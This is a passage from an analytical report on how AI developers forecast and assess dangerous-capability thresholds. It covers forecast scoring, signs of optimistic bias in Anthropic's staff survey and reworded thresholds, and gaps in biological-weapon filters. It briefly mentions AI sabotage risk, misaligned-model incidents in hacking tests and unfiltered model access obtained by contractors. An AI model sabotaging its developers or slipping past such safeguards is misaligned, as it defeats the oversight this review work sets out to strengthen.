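Anthropic concluded that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was far enough below the threshold but warned that its next model might not be, and it sped up work on its filters. The warning looks right in hindsight, and it also fit the evidence Anthropic had at the time. Nobody in the company's trials had produced a convincing plan for acquiring a biological weapon without critical failures, even with the model's help, but the model was starting to match or beat people on several automated biology tests. Some outside experts thought it made too many critical mistakes to get anyone to a working weapon, while others noticed marked improvement in certain areas.

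However, the activation of safeguards in May is weaker evidence for the forecast than it seems. According to Anthropic's report on those safeguards, the company decided after launching Sonnet 3.7 to apply them to its next most advanced model even if it had not yet found them necessary, so they would have been activated whether or not the forecast was right. Opus 4's result in the planning trial is better evidence because it did not depend on that decision. The result was too close to Anthropic's limit for the company to rule out danger.

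Precautions also make it harder to learn whether a forecast was right. When Anthropic released Opus 4, it said it would keep testing the model and might remove the protections if the model turned out to be below the threshold. Removing them would have marked the warning as a false alarm. A company that keeps its safeguards on has little reason to find out whether its model crossed the threshold. Keeping them on is sensible for safety, but it leaves the reviewer with no outcome to compare with the forecast.

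In February 2026, OpenAI was likewise still "treating" its new models as High in biology, while the evidence remained mixed. All the models it compared scored below the median expert's 42% on a test of correcting mistakes in published laboratory procedures, but they all beat the median expert's 22.1% on a virology test with images.

The outcome in the Astra entry is clearer, because OpenAI later confirmed its suspicion. But in its 7 August statement, OpenAI was assessing a model that already existed. To judge OpenAI's foresight, a reviewer would look for an earlier document estimating when its models would reach Critical. OpenAI could no longer rule out Critical six months after its first High rating for hacking, and a reviewer would want to know whether anyone at the company had expected that timing.

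**OpenAI's verdict changed when the scores hardly did.** OpenAI uses three kinds of test to decide whether a model might be High for hacking. The first consists of professional-level hacking puzzles. The second, CVE-Bench, measures how consistently a model can find and exploit real flaws in web applications. The third, Cyber Range, simulates attacks across a whole network. A model that passes all three might still not be High, because none of the tests involves a hardened target with active defenders.

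GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three, so OpenAI treated it as High while saying that it had no definitive evidence. It said the previous model, GPT-5.2-Codex, had not been consistent enough. Yet the two models did equally well on the puzzles, and on CVE-Bench the older model scored 87% and the newer one 90%. OpenAI ran 34 CVE-Bench challenges three times each, for 102 attempts. If it tested both models this way, the gap is about three attempts, and a difference of four or five percentage points could easily arise by chance.

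The later result is evidence about conditions in December, as a borrower's bankruptcy in January can be for a bank's auditor. GPT-5.2-Codex was probably close enough to the High threshold that "cannot rule out" would have described it better than "does not reach". The December verdict may still have been right, since OpenAI also had the network simulations and other evidence, and even GPT-5.3-Codex may have been below High.

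Google sets alert thresholds well below its Critical Capability Levels, but this buffer may have been too small. If a model does not reach the alert threshold, Google assumes that no model developed before the next regular round of tests will reach the critical level. That assumption holds only if capabilities grow fairly smoothly.

In May 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert threshold only for cyberattacks. Twelve weeks later Google released Deep Think, a version of Gemini 2.5 that works on several ideas in parallel. Google found that Deep Think had reached the alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and said it needed more study to tell whether the model had also reached the critical level. Deep Think scored much higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro on Humanity's Last Exam, at 34.8% against 21.6%. On RE-Bench, the research engineering test, the score Google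 reported rose from 0.73 to 0.96.

The buffer worked as intended if Deep Think had reached only the alert threshold. If it had reached the critical level, a model crossed the whole buffer in a single step, and Google's reason for relying on the alert thresholds no longer held. A reviewer should ask Google what its further study found, and whether the people who made the May forecast knew that Deep Think was in development, since a forecast about "models developed before the next regular testing interval" covered it. In Google's favour, it noticed that Deep Think was exceptional, tested it in full and added safeguards before release, which limited the damage if the forecast failed.

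By contrast, the crossing that Google predicted in its cyber warning had not happened some nine months later. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes in companies' documents, quotes the model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro. According to the card, both that model and Gemini 3 Pro had reached the alert threshold but did not give enough help to reach the critical level. Because the warning was about "the foreseeable future", which has no end date, it can never count as a false alarm.

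In February 2026 Anthropic judged that Opus 4.6 could not yet give uplift to well-resourced groups trying to make novel chemical or biological weapons. On 26 May it revised the threshold, saying this was to "better track the threat model of concern". The threshold had covered AI that could "significantly help" such groups, but now covers AI that can stand in for scarce human experts. In August, The Next Web reports, Anthropic said that its models might provide significant uplift to such groups but did not meet the new threshold.

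A February prediction that Anthropic's models would stay below this threshold until the end of August would have been correct under the new wording. But it should be scored by the old wording, under which it may well have been wrong. The February judgement about Opus 4.6 could still have been correct, because Anthropic had developed stronger models by August.

### How outside forecasters did

Comparing developers' forecasts with outsiders' could show whether people with no stake in the answer predict better. In 2024, a Google DeepMind team introduced tests of persuasion, hacking and other abilities in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*. The team also asked professional forecasters when a model would first reach certain scores on these tests. Their median answers ranged from 2025 to 2029, depending on the ability. Because each question named a test and a score, anyone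 who can run the tests on successive models can check how accurate the dates were. The companies' "near future" statements can't be checked this way. However, these are proxy tests, so a model that reaches the score may not be dangerous.

In July 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute published a study of AI and biological risk. It surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting contests. One question was when AI would match a top team of virologists on a difficult test of laboratory troubleshooting. The typical forecaster did not expect this before 2030, but tests that the institute arranged with SecureBio, which developed the test, suggested that OpenAI's o3 had already done it by April 2025.

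That forecast was about five years too late, and the forecasters had nothing to gain from predicting a later date. A developer whose forecast turns out too slow may therefore have made the same honest mistake as almost everyone else. The companies seem to have done better than the outsiders. When OpenAI wrote in February 2025 that its models were close to its High capability threshold, it had already run a virology troubleshooting test on an early version of o3. The two forecasts are not directly comparable, because one concerns a test score and the other concerns real help to a novice. But access to an unreleased model is an obvious advantage, and a panel of independent forecasters without it may be working from outdated information.

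The institute's median expert also put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI reached abilities such as matching the virologists. Reviewers will hardly ever be able to tell from experience which figure is right, because even if the true chance were 1.5% a year, there would be a 47% chance of no such epidemic in 50 years (0.985^50). They can therefore check forecasts of catastrophe only by examining the reasoning, unlike forecasts of test scores, which they can compare with results within months.

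### What a short record can prove

Suppose a reviewer finds several forecasts that missed, all in the direction that suited the developer. If errors were independent and equally likely to go either way, the chance that all *n* misses would be in that direction is 0.5^*n*, or about 6% for four misses and 3% for five. If the reviewer would have been just as struck by five misses in the opposite direction, the chance of a result that striking doubles to about 6%.

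Short records also make a real bias hard to detect. A developer whose errors are optimistic three times out of four would produce five optimistic misses out of five only 24% of the time (0.75^5), so a reviewer who required all five to be optimistic would usually fail to detect the bias. Detection is easier with 20 misses. An unbiased developer would produce 15 or more optimistic ones about 2% of the time, while this developer would do so about 62% of the time. But a company that releases a few major models a year could take a decade to accumulate 20 misses.

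The misses are rarely independent. If AI progress unexpectedly speeds up, every forecast in that period will be too slow, whoever made it and whichever danger it concerned, so five misses with that shared cause provide little more evidence than one.

By this standard, the forecasts in the table do not come close to showing that developers are generally too optimistic. Google's is the only likely miss in that direction, and a study's result would settle whether it was one. OpenAI and Anthropic expected to cross thresholds soon, and within about five months they acted as if they had. This record is good partly because a warning without a date is very hard to get wrong.

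A short record is much more useful for exposing a bad assumption than for measuring how often a developer is wrong. Even one failure can be informative when a developer has claimed that something will not happen. If a single model went from below an alert threshold to the critical level between two rounds of tests, that would show that the gap between the two levels was too small for at least that kind of model. Google would not need to see more cases before widening the gap or testing more often.

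### Scoring forecasts that have probabilities

If a forecaster states a probability, a reviewer can give credit for being nearly right and penalise false confidence. The usual measure is the Brier score, the mean squared error of the stated probabilities:

BS = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

The Brier score is the average of (pᵢ − oᵢ)² over all forecasts, where pᵢ is the probability given to event i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect score is 0, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25. Suppose a developer gives an 80% chance to a threshold crossing that happens, and 30% and 60% to two that do not. The squared errors are 0.04, 0.09 and 0.36, so the developer's Brier score is about 0.16.

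Forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they actually believe. If the true chance of an event is q and the forecaster states p, the expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), where lower is better. Only the first term depends on p, and it is smallest when p equals q. A developer that privately believes a crossing has a 60% chance should therefore expect a worse score from publishing 20% than from publishing 60%.

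None of the companies' forecasts in the table includes a number to put into this formula. Anthropic's "substantial probability" could mean 30%, 60% or 90%. If the event happened, those forecasts would score 0.49, 0.16 and 0.01, a range from poor to excellent. A reviewer could ask several readers what they took the phrase to mean and use the average, but the score would then depend partly on their interpretations. Besides, Anthropic said only that its next model *may* require the safeguards, and it is unclear what outcome would have made that false.

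Reviewers can score a forecast only if it gives a probability, a deadline and an event that someone other than the forecaster can recognise. A developer could write, for example, "We think there is a 40% chance that by 1 March novices using our best model will outperform trained scientists on this practical test." It can also give a separate probability that it will add safeguards by that date. Publishing both would keep reviewers from mistaking a precautionary decision for proof of a dangerous ability.

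Scores from a handful of forecasts are weak evidence of a forecaster's skill. Suppose a forecaster always gives a 70% probability to events that happen 70% of the time. Nobody could do better without more information, yet the expected Brier score is 0.21, only 0.04 better than always saying 50%. Each forecast scores either 0.09 or 0.49, so luck dominates a small sample. The forecaster would need about 84 independent forecasts for that advantage to be twice its standard error.

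Developers could build a track record faster by forecasting results that come in often. A company that runs ten dangerous capability tests on each of four models a year could record 40 predicted scores, with ranges, before testing. These forecasts would be partly related, so they would provide less information than 40 independent ones. Within a year or two, they would still show whether the company's ranges were too narrow and whether results were repeatedly at the high end of those ranges. Some of the scores could reveal sensitive information, but the company could file the forecasts with an outside body and publish only how accurate they were.

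### A wrong forecast or a wrong input

One entry in the table went wrong for a different reason. In May 2025 Anthropic first released models with filters meant to stop the models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. In August 2026 it disclosed that until April 2026 the filters had not covered any of the traffic through its human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to its models and rate the answers. Around 50,000 people had access to the models this way over the eleven months, according to The Next Web, and they generated about 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, but many of those vendors could not have screened out even the less skilled attackers Anthropic worries about.

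A setting intended for internal use caused the gap. It switched off both the blocking and the logging, so the exchanges never reached the staff and systems that look for misuse. Anthropic rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons as very low in its first Risk Report, published in February 2026, about nine months after the gap opened. In August, Anthropic said the risk in February had been "low" rather than very low.

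Anthropic wrongly assumed that its filters covered certain traffic. This was not a failed forecast, because the company had not misjudged how capable its models were or how fast they would improve. Someone could have discovered the gap in February by sending a forbidden test question through the contractors' platform or by looking for the missing logs. The equivalent in the bank's accounts would be a batch of loans missing from the records, which no choice of default rate could correct. The rule against hindsight does little to excuse such an error, because the relevant fact already existed and the company could have checked it.

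After a wrong forecast, a developer might widen its ranges, test more often or give more weight to people who disagreed, but after a wrong input, it has to check whether its other safeguards run where it thinks they do. Anthropic drew this conclusion itself and said the discovery made it more likely that there were similar problems it did not know about.

A second incident on the same platforms shows why it matters when a flaw appeared. In April 2026 Anthropic learned from an outside tip that a few contractors had obtained a key that let them use models outside their assigned work. The access had been open for several weeks, and for about two of those weeks it included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the blocking filters. If the flaw that allowed this access appeared only after the February report, the incident is not evidence that the report was wrong at the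 time, but it does bear on how long anyone should have relied on it.

Anthropic also raised its rating for the risk of misaligned models from "very low" to "low" in August, but for a different reason. It cited recent incidents in tests of hacking ability, and said that its arguments probably still supported "very low" but that the new rating reflected uncertainty. A reviewer should record this as a change of judgement and the filter gap as a correction of fact, even though the ratings moved by the same step.

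To find out whether anyone had misused the gap, Anthropic had its model Claude Sonnet 5 read every message that people had sent during the eleven months. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from exercises in which testers deliberately tried to get dangerous answers. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random 30 from the exercises, and found no clearly concerning misuse. This makes serious harm unlikely, provided that the model flagged most of the dangerous conversations. The February rating was still based on a wrong input, and these results cannot justify it because Anthropic did not have them when it published the rating.

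An outside reviewer might also have missed the error. Anthropic later admitted that the February report had not considered the human feedback platforms as a source of risk. A reviewer who tested every safeguard on every route the report described would have found the safeguards working and missed the route that was open.

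## Signs that an estimate leans towards the convenient answer

Optimistic bias is a tendency for estimates to suit the developer, which here usually means falling below the threshold. A developer's record is usually too short to show whether its errors lean one way, but a reviewer can still look for bias in how the developer made its latest estimate.

Random error makes some estimates too high and others too low, whereas bias shifts them in one direction. Suppose a model's true success rate on a set of tasks is 60%. Team A tests it five times and gets 48%, 55%, 62%, 64% and 71%. Team B gets 50%, 53%, 54%, 55% and 58%. Team A's results are more scattered, but they average 60%. Team B's average 54%, which is six percentage points too low, and more tests of the same kind would not remove that bias.

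A developer's estimate can be biased without anyone deliberately misreporting it, for example by publishing 54% when they know the answer is 60%. Staff who want to release a model may check a worrying result three times and a reassuring one once, and sincerely believe the answer they end up with. A developer that gives a wide range, such as 45% to 75%, is being honest about its uncertainty, and the width alone is not a sign of bias.

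Outsiders can seldom measure bias directly, as in the Team B example, because they don't know the true figure. They must rely on signs in the developer's methods, which also appear in honest work. If a reviewer thinks there is a 30% chance that an assessment is biased, and then finds a sign that appears in 60% of biased assessments and 30% of neutral ones, the chance of bias rises to 46% (0.18 ÷ 0.39). That justifies a closer look but does not prove bias. A second sign of the same strength would raise the chance to 63% if the two signs were independent, but it would raise it less if one cause explained both.

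| Sign | How it can lower the estimate | Possible innocent reason | What a reviewer can ask for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading questions | People give the answer that the wording suggests | People answer better if they know what a survey is for | The exact wording |
| Worrying answers rechecked more than reassuring ones | Mistakes get corrected in only one direction | Surprising answers are more often mistakes | The same check on a random sample of reassuring answers |
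| A softer test after the model passes a hard one | Evidence of danger stops counting | The old test measured the wrong thing | The verdict that the old test would have given |
| A threshold reworded as models approach it | A crossing becomes a non-crossing | Vague wording causes no trouble until a model gets close | The verdict under both wordings |
| A summary firmer than the evidence | Readers who stop at the summary miss the doubts | Short summaries leave things out | The summary and the detailed text side by side |

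### The staff survey on Claude Opus 4.6

In February 2026, Anthropic had to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 could "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic", then one of its thresholds. Most of its automated tests were saturated. According to the model's system card, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff.

Anthropic asked 16 technical staff whether the model could, with better scaffolding and tools, become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Eleven said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said the model could already do the job. Five of the 16 (31%) therefore gave answers suggesting that the model was at or near the threshold. If the 16 were a random sample, the share of all technical staff who would have answered this way could plausibly be from 14% to 56%.

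Anthropic then contacted all five. Several had given other answers that seemed inconsistent, such as doubting that the model could handle week-long tasks even with human help, or reporting that it had sped up their own work very little. According to Anthropic, each either had been thinking of an easier or different threshold or became more pessimistic about the model on reflection. In its February Risk Report, Anthropic wrote that "none of the participants" believed the model met the threshold.

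METR examined this part of the Risk Report in a review published in May 2026. Anthropic gave METR the survey questions and summaries of the follow-up conversations, which showed that one of the five never directly answered the question about replacing a researcher. Anthropic had counted this person as a "no" because they were "clearly answering something different". METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) proposes a more accurate summary: one person did not directly answer, and the other 15 put the chance below 50%.

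"Below 50%" was also the lowest answer on offer, so the result would have been the same whether all 15 respondents saw a 1% or a 45% chance that the model could replace a researcher. METR rated this a significant problem because Anthropic was using the survey to support a conclusion that the risk was very low. METR recommended adding an option for chances below 1% or letting people enter any percentage.

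The wording may have encouraged low answers too. Anthropic titled the survey "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey" and told staff at the start that their answers would be one of the main inputs in ruling ASL-4 out or in. ASL-4 was the set of safeguards then associated with the threshold. The most important question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months", so staff who read that label learned which answer the company expected. METR rated the wording a minor issue and saw nothing improper in telling staff the purpose of the survey.

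The follow-up could have distorted the count even if nobody felt any pressure. Suppose 100 people answer a similar question. Thirty think the model could do the job and 70 think it could not, but a tenth of each group misread the question and give the opposite answer. The first count is 34 yes answers (27 + 7). Rechecking everyone would correct this to 30. Rechecking only the yes answers removes the seven mistaken ones but misses the three people who mistakenly said no, which leaves 27. That is slightly closer to the truth than 34, but too low.

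Anthropic had good reason to query the five respondents whose answers seemed inconsistent, but it should have checked the other eleven for inconsistencies too. At least one respondent reported that the model had raised their productivity by 700%, and a reviewer would want to know whether that person also said the model was unlikely to replace a researcher. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed the five hard, though it saw only summaries of its conversations with them.

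Anthropic had also changed whom it surveyed. Earlier surveys had focused on the heaviest users of its models, while this one deliberately included people from general research channels and infrastructure roles. Anthropic explained that heavy users' work may be unusually easy to automate, but admitted that people who have used a model less find it harder to judge. It also reported that estimates of productivity gains were "more modest" than in the earlier surveys. The change in sample could explain the lower estimates even if the models did not differ.

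METR doubted that staff could answer such survey questions accurately. Its randomised trials on software developers had made it sceptical of what people report about AI's effect on their work. It was especially sceptical when people had to guess how much more a model they had barely used could do with better tools. This is a reason to give the survey less weight, but it is not evidence of optimistic bias, since inaccurate answers could be too high or too low.

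### Why METR agreed with the conclusion anyway

METR agreed that Opus 4.6 and Anthropic's less capable models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research, but it did not think Anthropic's report had shown this. In a summary of its original review, METR says it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied on the report alone.

Evidence that appeared after the release of Opus 4.6 persuaded METR. METR had run its own evaluations of the model, and the public had used it for months without any credible report that it had largely automated a dangerous field of research. Anthropic also privately shared details of how its staff used the model and examples of its mistakes, which METR found useful but not enough without the outside evidence. Anthropic could not have relied on months of public use when it decided to release the model.

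METR also objected to the argument Anthropic built on the survey. A model that cannot fully automate AI research might still do all the engineering and experiments while people choose the direction, and that could speed up progress enormously. Anthropic also treated the automation of AI research as an early warning of automation in other fields, such as weapons development. METR thought this was probably right but wanted an explicit argument for it.

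METR wrote two versions of its review, one of the report as it stood in April and one that anticipated corrections. It expected Anthropic to mention the missing answer and to say that the survey had asked about "modest" improvements to scaffolding, since the report had left out the word "modest". With those corrections, METR no longer objected to how Anthropic presented the evidence, but it still objected to the reasoning. The missing answer, the one-sided follow-up, the wording of the questions and the omitted word all made the model look further from the threshold, though METR did not accuse Anthropic of bias.

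### Tests that stop counting

Before relying on the survey, Anthropic used tests with fixed cut-offs. One was a set of small AI research projects, and its designer judged that a score of 0.6 would match an entry-level researcher. Opus 4.6 scored 0.613. Another test involved speeding up low-level code. Anthropic estimated that an expert would need about 40 hours to make the code 300 times faster. Opus 4.6 made it 190 times faster with Anthropic's standard scaffold and 427 times faster with an experimental one.

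After these results, Anthropic relied on a survey with no cut-off. It said it would "broadly expect" many staff to answer yes in most areas of research if a model had crossed the threshold, but did not say how many. Nobody can tell whether five of 16 would have been enough, because Anthropic queried those answers before settling on a result.

There is a strong innocent explanation for Anthropic's switch to other evidence. It had designed the tests to rule danger out, so a high score did not show that the model was above the threshold. The tests used short tasks with clear goals, while a real researcher has to manage vague projects for weeks, which staff said the model could not do. Anthropic also admitted that its case was "more tenuous than for any previous model" and published a report on sabotage risks, as it would have had to do if the model had crossed the threshold. The missing cut-off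 is harder to excuse, because Anthropic could have chosen one before anyone answered.

Anthropic also moved a cut-off in a biology trial. Experts with PhDs wrote a protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus, and graders looked for up to 18 critical failures. Anthropic had previously said that an average below 4.5 failures would be an important sign of growing ability. After consulting experts, it changed the cut-off to 1.8 for Opus 4.6, saying this better represented the obstacles to carrying out a protocol in the physical world. Participants using Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 failures, so the change did not affect the verdict. But if a later model brought the average down to 3, it would no longer meet the cut-off.

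### Summaries that are firmer than the evidence

The same biology trial shows how a summary can leave out an important detail. In the conclusions near the start of the system card, Anthropic says Opus 4.6 was slightly less helpful to the experts than Opus 4.5, and uses this to support its claim that Opus 4.6 is below the threshold for novel weapons. Much later, Anthropic explains that the experts had three days with Opus 4.6 and four with Opus 4.5. The extra day might explain Opus 4.5's better result.

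In the summary of the February Risk Report, Anthropic says Opus 4.6 is "far from being able to fully automate" research in key fields. In the detailed section, it first makes the weaker claim that the model is "not at (or very close to)" that point. It later uses "far" again, but adds that this is getting harder to demonstrate with concrete evaluations. The summary omits that caveat. Anthropic also says that the model's limits are enough to call the risk "low for the time being", and later in the section calls it "very low" because of the same limits. Anthropic has since treated the difference between these ratings as significant enough to announce a move from one to the other.

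A developer may also accept objections to a conclusion without changing it. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi complains that Anthropic several times concedes a version of the blogger's objections in the August 2026 report but keeps its conclusions. However, Anthropic did raise its rating for the risk from misaligned models in that report.

### Thresholds that change as models approach them

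If a developer rewords a threshold, a model that was above it can fall below it without changing. Anthropic makes such changes fairly easy to check by publishing redlines, marked-up copies that show what changed between versions. Readers can compare the February 2026 wording on automated research with Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). The table adds earlier revisions and changes at the other two companies.

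| Who and when | Old wording | New wording | Reason given | Effect on the bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | A model that can replicate and adapt on its own needs stronger safeguards | Such a model needs further tests, and Anthropic speeds up its preparations | At the levels first considered, the ability does not call for those safeguards | Rose |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Persuasion is a tracked danger, and Critical if a model could persuade "almost anyone" to act against their interests | OpenAI no longer tracks persuasion in this framework | It does not meet the criteria for severe harm | Removed |
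| Anthropic, February 2026 | Two thresholds: automating an entry-level researcher's work, and dramatically accelerating progress | One threshold: the model could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year" | Part of a complete rewrite, mainly because one company cannot keep the whole industry safe | Rose, because the easier threshold disappeared |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | As above | Models could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers, or progress is twice as fast as it would be without AI's help, plausibly because of automation | Readers found the old wording unclear | Ruled out an easier reading |
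| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | Critical Capability Levels | The same levels, plus lower Tracked Capability Levels in some domains | Some risks are significant before they are critical | Lower bar added |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | "Significantly help" skilled teams make weapons far more damaging than COVID-19 | Stand in for scarce experts in making weapons at least comparable to COVID-19 | To track the danger better | Rose for ability, fell for damage |
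| Anthropic, July 2026 | Progress is double what it would be without AI's help, and the trend "could lead" to more acceleration | Progress is also double the fastest sustained rate seen before AI helped much, and the trend "seems likely to lead" to more acceleration | Steady or slowing progress should not count | Rose |

The July change can raise the required pace of progress but never lower it. Let r be the current pace, r₀ the pace Anthropic would expect without much help from AI, and r₁ the fastest pace it saw over at least three generations of models before AI helped much. The April wording required r ≥ 2r₀, while the July wording requires r ≥ 2 × max(r₀, r₁). Suppose progress used to run at 10 units a year and would have slowed to 5 without AI, but AI keeps it at 10. This counts as a doubling under the April wording, but progress would have to reach 20 units a year under the July wording.

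Anthropic's argument for the change is reasonable. It wants the threshold to mark the start of runaway self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. If AI is only making up for a slowdown elsewhere, progress may continue at its old pace. But the slowdown could end. If a chip shortage caused it, for example, new factories could restore the old growth while AI kept doing much of the research. Anthropic would then recognise the danger later under the new wording than under the old.

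The April change excluded a reading that some of Anthropic's own evidence might have satisfied. Anthropic said in its update notes that the February wording could be read as doubling either the pace of progress or researchers' productivity, and that it had meant the pace of progress. In the February survey, the median estimate was that Opus 4.6 had doubled productivity (a 100% increase). Anthropic had good grounds for its choice, because "two years of progress in one" most naturally describes progress, and doubling researchers' output does not double progress if they are short of computing power. The survey answers were also unreliable. A reviewer should still note that the clarification removed the reading closest to being met.

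The timing of the February rewrite looks worse. On 10 February, Anthropic said it was increasingly hard to rule out that its models could automate an entry-level researcher's work, and two weeks later it removed that threshold. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi accuses the company of moving the goalposts and calls for another threshold between the abilities of Opus 4.6 and a doubling of progress. Anthropic says in the policy that earlier or more easily measured thresholds may be sensible.

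Yet the same rewrite introduced a threshold for models that could plausibly sabotage their developers, and Anthropic immediately said that some of its models had crossed it. Crossing the old research threshold would have required Anthropic to explain how it was controlling the danger from misaligned models. Crossing the new sabotage threshold also requires it to describe that danger, so part of the obligation remained. A reviewer who looked only at the research threshold would see it raised each time and miss that the policy had also become stricter in another respect.

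The May revision sets a higher bar for the model but also covers weapons that are less destructive, so it could apply to a model that the old wording would have missed. To its credit, Anthropic included enough information in its August report for readers to apply the old wording themselves.

Developers can also keep a threshold unchanged but weaken the safeguards required when a model crosses it. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its security standard for models with dangerous biological abilities, so that the standard no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the main danger came from large numbers of people getting round a model's safeguards, and that the few employees able to steal the model would add little to that danger. That may be correct, but Anthropic relaxed the standard just before it first had to meet it, for Claude Opus 4, later that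 month.

OpenAI first revised its framework in April 2025, two months after saying that its models were on the cusp of a High rating in biology. The revision dropped the "low" and "medium" ratings to concentrate on High and Critical, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI had previously said it would not release a model that presented more than a medium risk. The revision also added an exception for cases where rivals release dangerous models. Experts disagreed about whether the revision was an improvement.

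OpenAI justified dropping persuasion by saying it would track only risks that were plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. thezvi found this unconvincing in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, and Google DeepMind still covers harmful manipulation in its framework. Other parts of the revision don't suggest a lean. OpenAI measures help with biological weapons against the tools of 2021. If it used the latest tools instead, each model would be compared with a stronger predecessor, and none might ever seem to add much. Another critic, ailabwatch, thought the High threshold for AI self-improvement was not too high in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*.

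OpenAI had an opportunity to move a threshold in August 2026. Eleven days after OpenAI said that Astra might be Critical for hacking, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was revising its safety framework. OpenAI could have waited for a more convenient definition, but it rated Astra Critical under the existing version.

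Google DeepMind added a lower tier, which is evidence against optimistic bias because it gives the company more occasions to act. But the company also seems to have dropped its fixed testing interval, and testing less often can delay the discovery that a model has crossed a threshold, even if the threshold hasn't changed.

Revising a threshold when models get close to it is weak evidence of bias by itself, because that is when vague wording starts to cause disputes. The reviewer can ask whether the developer would have accepted the same argument if it had led to a lower threshold, and whether anyone raised the problem before the latest results came in. Developers could resolve much of the doubt by assessing at least one more model under both wordings, as companies restate last year's accounts when they change an accounting policy.

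### Reasons to exaggerate

Developers can also benefit from making their models sound more dangerous than they are. A warning about a powerful new model attracts publicity, and investors may take it as proof that the company is ahead of its rivals. OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, a conclusion it had reached only the night before. Although the announcement could be read as an advertisement for an unreleased product, it came with a pause in work and tighter security, which makes it more credible than a warning alone.

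The incentives to exaggerate and to understate do not necessarily cancel out. A developer that wants both publicity and freedom to release may find "close to the threshold" the most convenient verdict, because it sounds impressive but need not trigger new safeguards. OpenAI's "on the cusp" in biology and Anthropic's "gray zone" for Opus 4.6 both fit this pattern, although Anthropic took on extra work by writing its sabotage report.

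A reviewer can compare what a developer tells customers and investors with what it says in its safety reports, as the bank's auditor compared the bank's business plan with its loan-loss provision. If the developer advertises that a model can do a researcher's job but tells safety reviewers that it cannot, the developer has to explain the difference.

### Why openness attracts criticism

Most of these signs come from documents that Anthropic chose to publish or share. It disclosed the survey's first answers, the scores above its own cut-offs and the changes to its policy. In 2024, it also reported finishing a round of evaluations three days late. If Anthropic had published only "our staff do not believe the model meets the threshold", nobody outside the company could have objected to the follow-up.

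In *Claude Opus 4.6*, a post about the system card, thezvi was dismayed that Anthropic had relied on a staff survey but said that every other company's system was worse. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) was more positive about a different part of Anthropic's work, and found the evidence in that report "generally clearly represented".

A simple count of suspicious signs is unfair to developers that disclose more. Suppose one company publishes 200 details that outsiders can check and 10 look suspicious (5%), while another publishes 20 and 4 look suspicious (20%). The count makes the first company look worse, even though its rate is a quarter of the second's. Developers could therefore look less biased by publishing less, so reviewers should take account of how much each developer has disclosed and ask for the missing details before concluding that a short report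 is unbiased.

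## An outside estimate of whether AI has doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic

Outsiders have seldom been able to make their own estimate to compare with an AI developer's, because the company holds most of the data. In the autumn of 2026, METR did so for Anthropic's acceleration threshold, which is a doubling of the pace of AI progress that is plausibly due to AI doing the research. After eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data, METR estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, almost exactly at the threshold. Five days after METR published its estimate, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold.

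### What counts as a doubling

Under version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic can meet the threshold for automated AI research even if its models could not replace all its researchers. Anthropic can instead "observe or expect" a doubling in the pace at which overall AI capabilities improve, so a forecast can count as well as a measurement. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling. A doubling caused by more staff, more computing power or a general rise in productivity would not count.

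Doubling the rate means making two years of normal progress in one. Anthropic gives an example in which the computing power used for training triples in a normal year, and better algorithms make that computing power three times as effective. Together these raise effective compute ninefold. Two such years would raise it 9 × 9 = 81-fold, so a company that has doubled its pace gains 81-fold in a single year. An 18-fold gain would fall far short. If effective compute used to grow by a factor of G each year and now grows by a factor of H, the new pace relative to the old one is

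r = ln H / ln G

For an 18-fold gain, r is only about 1.3.

In this example, AI would have to triple the pace of algorithmic progress to double the pace of overall progress. If computing power still triples each year, algorithms have to supply the remaining 27-fold gain, which is three years of progress at their usual threefold rate (3 × 3 × 3).

Since the July revision, the threshold has required the current pace of progress to be double both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has observed without such help. The trend must also seem likely to lead to more acceleration. Because the threshold concerns a trend, Anthropic can cross it even if it judges that none of its models could replace its researchers. The definition gives no minimum probability at which Anthropic counts as expecting a doubling.

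### From "less than a factor of 2" to "met"

Anthropic's public position changed a great deal in three months. In *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Zinner (2026) compared successive versions of Anthropic's prospectus, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, with its safety reports.

| Date in 2026 | Document | What Anthropic told readers |
|---|---|---|
| August | Risk Report, covering the period up to 15 July | Leading indicators pointed to acceleration "by less than a factor of 2" |
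| 26 October | Prospectus | It might not recognise a significant acceleration until afterwards |
| 2 November | First amendment | It "may imminently meet" the threshold, and had failed to recognise an acceleration in time before |
| 9 November | System card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | It did not consider that this model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
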